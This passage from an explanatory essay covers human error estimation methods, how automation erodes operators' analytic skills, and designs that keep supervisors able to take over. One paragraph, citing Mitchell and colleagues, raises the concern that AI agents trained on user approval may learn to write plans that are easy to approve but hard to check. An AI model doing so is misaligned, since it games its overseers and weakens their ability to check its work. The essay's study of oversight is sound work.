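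SPAR-H uses the same stress multiplier for diagnosis and action, so these results are not evidence that stress harms analysis more than practised responses. The prescribed action has an advantage because its base error rate is lower and it leaves out the complexity.

The multipliers rest largely on judgement. Boring and Blackman explain that the developers matched most of them to entries in a 1983 handbook of human error rates and used their own judgement for the rest. "Highly complex", for example, corresponds to six alarms at once, far fewer than the Toledo operators faced. The handbook gives a failure rate of 0.25 for diagnosis under extreme stress, five times SPAR-H's 0.05, but says there are few data because such research is difficult and raises ethical problems.

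The factors may also overlap. The first version of SPAR-H, in 1995, had a single factor for complexity, stress and workload. A later version separated them, so an analyst can now multiply by 5 for stress and by 5 again for complexity, although a fault may be stressful mainly because it is complex. According to SPAR-H's own documentation, the factors may not be independent and their effects may not multiply. The 0.72 is therefore best read as "very likely to fail".

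A newer method from the NRC, IDHEAS-ECA, divides the task more finely. It separates failing to detect a problem from failing to understand it, choosing badly, acting wrongly and coordinating badly with other teams. Each condition can then affect each kind of failure differently. The analyst also estimates separately how likely it is that time will run out, and combines the results:

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − chance of running out of time) × (1 − chance of failing for another reason)

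If the two chances are 10 and 20 per cent, the combined chance is 28 per cent. The NRC database behind IDHEAS-ECA includes simulator records, experiments and operating experience from nuclear and other industries, along with some expert judgement. The commission has paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for how the method combines conditions. The method is better suited to testing whether stress affects understanding more than it affects action, but only if researchers supply data on people under serious threat.

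### Higher automation and slower recovery

These calculations leave out how people are affected by rarely having to think for themselves. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on the degree of automation, which is low when software only gathers or highlights information and high when it also recommends or carries out an action. As the degree rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

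Griffiths and colleagues tested the effect with 204 students in simulated air traffic control. For half of the students, software highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. In both groups, the software missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts, which the students had to catch.

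Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts. An aircraft at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the 5-mile minimum separation. But the two groups resolved similar shares of the missed conflicts, and the students who made their own decisions raised more false alarms. The experiment supports the view that more automation slowed the students' responses, but not that it caused a general loss of ability.

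The students also rated their workload and fatigue from 1 to 10 every three minutes. When a student rated their workload one point above their own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict were 1.75 times lower. An extra point of fatigue made the odds 1.4 times lower. These figures are tentative because the researchers did not induce stress, and an earlier study by the same group had found no effect of workload.

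Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose that with modest automation people mishandle 2 per cent of routine cases and 10 per cent of automation failures, and that with high automation they mishandle 0.5 per cent of routine cases and 30 per cent of failures. High automation then leads to fewer mistakes overall if it fails in less than about 7 per cent of cases. But if mishandling a failure does ten times as much harm as a routine mistake, high automation does less harm overall only if it fails in less than about 0.7 per cent of cases.

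### Losing the ability to analyse

The students in that experiment had used the automation for less than two hours. Supervisors who use automation for years may also lose skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than usual. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Those who said their minds stayed on the flight while the automation was flying did better.

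This matters for supervisors because the ability to analyse seems to fade faster than practised control. But the study included only 16 pilots, and nobody had tested them years earlier, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopy records from four Polish clinics before and after they introduced AI software that highlights suspicious growths. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. Spotting a growth is closer to recognition than to analysis, so automation may weaken recognition as well as analysis.

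In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this concern to people who supervise AI agents, software that carries out a series of steps by itself. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who spend their days approving an agent's work get less practice at gathering and questioning evidence. They add that developers often train AI systems on users' approval. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, an agent may learn to write plans that are easy to approve and hard to check.

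Mitchell and colleagues argue a position rather than report an experiment. Much of their evidence comes from users' own reports and from studies of people writing or programming with AI, not supervising it in an emergency. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that an agent acts rather than just returning results, so its user has to follow a whole plan as it unfolds. That is a good reason to expect the supervisor's job to be harder, but it doesn't show how quickly skills fade.

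### When the fault does not fit the plan

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways Airbus hit a flock of geese shortly after taking off from New York and lost almost all thrust from both engines. The airline's checklist for a double engine failure was written for an aircraft at cruising height, with plenty of time to restart the engines. The crew were at about 3,000 feet and had time to complete only part of it. Long before the checklist called for it, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail that kept the aircraft's electrical systems and flight protections working. He landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, and all 155 people on board survived.

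The crew followed the prepared steps only where those steps helped. To do that, a supervisor needs to know why each step is there as well as how to carry it out.

The case also shows that slow analysis does not suit every novel emergency. The captain had very little time to compare options, and much of what he did came from long practice. One success is weak evidence of how often improvisation works, because crews who improvised badly are less well known.

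### Making people stop and think

Designers can try to protect analysis by slowing people down, which Mitchell and colleagues call "strategic friction". A system might have reviewers record their own answer before it shows them the AI's, or ask them at an important moment what evidence would change their mind.

There is some evidence that friction works in calm conditions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions about meals with an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong. People who had to answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it accepted fewer of its mistakes than people who saw the advice with an explanation. They also liked these designs less.

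Nobody in that experiment was under threat, so we can't tell from it whether friction would help in an emergency. It might do harm, because a question on the screen takes time and may push the readings the supervisor is trying to compare out of working memory. Even an official with 75 seconds to review each claim loses a fifth of that time to a 15-second question.

Designers can reduce this problem by letting supervisors put a plant into a safe state quickly and making them stop and think only before taking it out of that state. For example, one press of a button could stop the plant, while restarting it or switching off a protection could require a second person and a written reason.

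Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues list, including enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks and auditing past decisions, don't depend on the supervisor's judgement in the moment. They could therefore still work when the supervisor is tired or afraid.

### Keeping people able to take over

Practicing in quiet periods is the most direct way to counter skill loss. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display while doing other tasks in a flight simulation. Some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. Once the task was automatic again, they noticed more of the automation's failures than people who had never taken over. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI.

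A benefits office could have officials decide a few claims each week before they see the software's decision, and a refinery could have operators practice handling unfamiliar faults on a simulator. Such practice reduces output, so managers under productivity pressure will be tempted to cancel it. It also has to include diagnosis, because a supervisor who only rehearses known steps gets no practice at analysis.

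Supervisors also need reasons they can check quickly. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 193 people chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 120 missions, with up to 60 seconds per choice. An aid recommended one vehicle and was reliable either 65 or 90 per cent of the time. Everyone saw how it scored the vehicles, but half also saw how it had adjusted each score for conditions such as a thunderstorm, and could compare those adjustments with the figures on the map.

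People who saw the adjustments decided faster and more accurately, and reported a lower workload. They were also less likely to reject good advice from the less reliable aid. But the extra detail did not stop people from accepting the more reliable aid's mistakes, perhaps because they had stopped checking. Showing people the reasons therefore makes checking easier but doesn't ensure that they check, so an organisation still has to plant errors or audit some decisions to find out whether they do.

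When nobody can diagnose a fault in time, the best response to have prepared is often one that people can undo. If software flags a benefit claim as suspicious, the office can keep paying while an official investigates and recover the money later, whereas a claimant who loses a home because payments stopped can't easily get it back. A refinery can send a doubtful stream to an empty tank if staff have kept one empty. Both choices cost something every time, and managers have to accept that cost before the emergency. Sometimes no reversible response is available. The captain of the Vincennes believed that he might lose his ship if he waited, and he could not call back a missile that had reached its target.
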